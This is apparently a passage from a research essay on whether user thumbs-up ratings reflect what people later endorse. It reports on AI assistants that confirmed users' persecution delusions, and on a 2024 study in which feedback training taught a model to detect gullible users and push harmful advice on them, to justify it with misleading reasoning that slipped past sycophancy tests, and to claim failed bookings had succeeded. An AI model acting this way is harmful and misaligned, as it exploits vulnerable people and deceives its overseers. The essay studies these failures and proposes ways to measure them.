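The researchers then looked for signs in the conversations that harm had actually followed. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed signs of distorted beliefs and 0.018% showed signs of distorted actions. The two groups of users reacted very differently.

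People who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the assistant often came back and expressed regret. Some felt the words weren't theirs, and the study reports the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the feedback data, conversations of this kind had far fewer thumbs-ups than average. People who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, even after acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. Their conversations had more thumbs-ups than average.

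This contrast is the most useful evidence so far on whether people endorse what they rated highly, but it partly reflects how the researchers identified distorted action. They often relied on the user's expression of regret, so low ratings in that group are unsurprising. The finding about beliefs is more informative because it suggests that asking people later would reveal advice that felt wrong once they had followed it, but could miss advice that changed what they believed.

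Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The figures probably undercount harm because they leave out anyone who never returned or who felt regret only a year later. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The model's classifications are imperfect too, although over 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

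A further experiment tested whether the preference for such replies carries over into a reward model. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each and let a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers choose among them. Its choices barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Training on this broader standard had apparently avoided the strong preference for disempowering answers that thumbs-up data might produce, but it did not eliminate such answers.

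### Users in crisis

Passing states matter most when they are severe, and a large service will have many users in severe states even if they are a tiny share of the total. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the estimates considerably.

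The Claude study found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or immediate danger, in about one conversation in 300. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, because it counts conversations instead of people and covers a much wider range of problems.

OpenAI's figures show how many people might be affected, but not how they rate what they read. The Claude study comes closer to showing this. In its most serious group of cases, users who believed they were being watched or persecuted kept asking the assistant whether they were right. It answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED", and they treated each answer as further proof. In another group, users came to believe they were prophets or divine beings. Most of the conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality escalated in this way.

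Sharma and colleagues also cite *Delusional experiences emerging from AI chatbot interactions or "AI psychosis"* (2025), a viewpoint article, as evidence that long conversations with chatbots have been linked to delusions and real harm. This link doesn't show whether the conversations or the delusions came first. Someone who is becoming psychotic may spend more time with a chatbot, and the chatbot may then make the delusion worse.

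Ratings given during a delusion are a poor guide to what the person would want when well. Someone who believes that a chatbot has uncovered a plot against her has good reason to give it a thumbs-up, and she may do so sincerely and consistently. If Dana has had a few drinks, waiting until the next morning to ask her would help, but a delusion can last for months, and the conversations may be helping to sustain it.

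### Training on susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that when a system can tell users apart, everyone else's ratings do not outweigh those of a few users who reward harmful replies.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. After each round of conversations, they trained it with KTO on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then repeated the process. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Some simulated users, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest preferred sound advice.

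Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the others properly. Each user's background information contained clues, such as a description of someone as easily convinced. The researchers got similar results when they removed any statement that the user was gullible, so the model could use less obvious clues.

The 98% of users who are not gameable offer little protection if the model can recognise the other 2%. Suppose a harmful reply scores 1 point more than a sensible one with gameable users and 1 point less with everyone else. Giving it to everybody changes the average score by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. But giving it only to gameable users raises the average by 0.02, so training favours it, and would do so however small the group was. If Dana makes more typing errors after drinking,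 the model could use them to recognise when she has been drinking.

The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training, which did little even when it made up 75% of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped but sometimes led to subtler harmful behaviour. In a second setting, a travel-booking model had learned to claim success when the booking tool failed. When it was trained on filtered data, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of the trip.

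Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on these tests. Its written reasoning was also misleading, usually justifying harmful advice as good for the user. Developers who judge replies by their effect on users' welfare therefore can't rely on a model's own explanation of how its advice helps.

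All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what the gameable ones would reward. The experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit such users if they exist. They don't show how many such users there are or whether a commercial system has done this.

Later evidence supports parts of the argument. The GPT-4o update showed that feedback from real users can favour an agreeable model enough to affect a release, although OpenAI did not report that the model treated susceptible people differently. The Claude study found that the risk of disempowerment rose with the severity of users' vulnerability. Targeting would produce that pattern, but so would a model that treats everyone alike if vulnerable users ask it for more reassurance. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback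 made models better at convincing real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Those evaluators were not the models' users, so the study doesn't test targeting either.

Developers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the same request with different user backgrounds, before and after training on thumbs-up data. If training made its advice worse only for the backgrounds that suggest dependence, the ratings would be the likely cause.

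### Problems with later judgements

Someone who looks back on advice knows more than she did when she got it, but she may judge it by a result that depended partly on luck. Suppose careful advice turns out well for 80% of the people who follow it and reckless advice for 40%. If everyone judges by results, 20% of the people who got careful advice will condemn it, and 40% of those who got reckless advice will praise it. Developers can still see which advice is better by averaging over many people, but one person's regret is weak evidence that she was badly advised.

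People also have reasons to defend what they have done. If Dana resigns and can't get her job back, she may persuade herself that she was right because admitting a mistake would be painful. If she stays, she may come to think that she never really wanted to leave. Either way, her later approval might reflect what she has got used to.

Her mood also matters when the developers ask for a second rating, because the request might reach her at her desk on a bad Monday or on another evening out. The snack experiment suggests that people's current state can affect what they choose for another day, and their state could also affect how they judge the past.

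These are reasons to treat a later judgement as further evidence, not automatically as a correction of the first. They don't show that the two judgements are equally good. If Dana withdraws her thumbs-up after learning that she has only three weeks' savings, she can say what she had overlooked, but if she withdraws it only because she is tired, she gives the developers no reason to prefer her second answer.

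Few studies have collected both an initial rating and a later judgement from the same person. The shopping experiment did, but only minutes apart. Sharma and colleagues describe two randomised trials from 2025 of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to people's psychological or social wellbeing. This is a reason to doubt that high ratings reflect lasting benefits, but measuring wellbeing doesn't establish whether someone still approves of a particular reply.

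### A study that could settle it

A better study would recruit people who already use an assistant for personal decisions and ask each of them about the same reply several times. With their consent, it could work as follows:

1. At the start, participants say how they want the assistant to treat them when they are upset, and which results in their lives they would count as good.
2. When a participant asks for advice, the assistant randomly gives either an agreeable reply or a more balanced one. Independent reviewers have checked that both are safe.
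3. She rates the reply at once and answers a short question about her mood, tiredness and drinking.
4. She sees the same exchange again the next morning and three months later, without her earlier rating, and rates it each time.

By the next morning she will usually be calmer but won't yet know how things turned out. After three months she will know much more. If her opinion changes overnight, the change in her state is a likely reason, and if it changes only later, the outcome is a more likely one.

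The researchers would need the balanced replies for comparison because ratings also change by chance. Suppose 80% of replies get a thumbs-up and 10% of all ratings flip at random. Then 8% of replies lose a thumbs-up and only 2% gain one, which looks like regret even though nobody has reconsidered. If people withdraw 15% of their thumbs-ups for agreeable replies and 10% for balanced ones, the extra five points are harder to explain as noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 700 people in each group who gave a thumbs-up and later answered again.

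Different results would favour different views of what the reward should follow:

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| People withdraw approval of both kinds of reply equally often | Taking the first rating as given, because the later one adds little |
| They withdraw more approval of agreeable replies by the next morning | Deferring to calmer judgement |
| They do so only after learning how things turned out | Correcting for mistaken beliefs, or collecting feedback in hindsight |
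| Their approval rises and falls with their state whenever researchers ask | Keeping a separate reward for each state, with a rule for choosing |
| They keep approving although their lives go worse by the measures they chose | Giving more weight to welfare than to approval |

The support would be partial in each case. Someone who thinks people are entitled to their choices in the moment could accept any of these results and still say the first rating should count. But she would have to defend that position to participants who had said beforehand that they wanted the assistant to ask them again in the morning.

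The same design would not work for people in psychosis or mania. At OpenAI's estimated rate, finding 700 of them would mean screening about a million weekly users, and it would be wrong to randomly assign any of them to receive flattering replies. Researchers could instead ask people who have recovered to review their own conversations, with a clinician's help, and say which replies they wish they had received. People who are still unwell or have stopped using the service would be the least likely to take part, so the results would probably miss the most lasting delusions and some of the strongest regrets.
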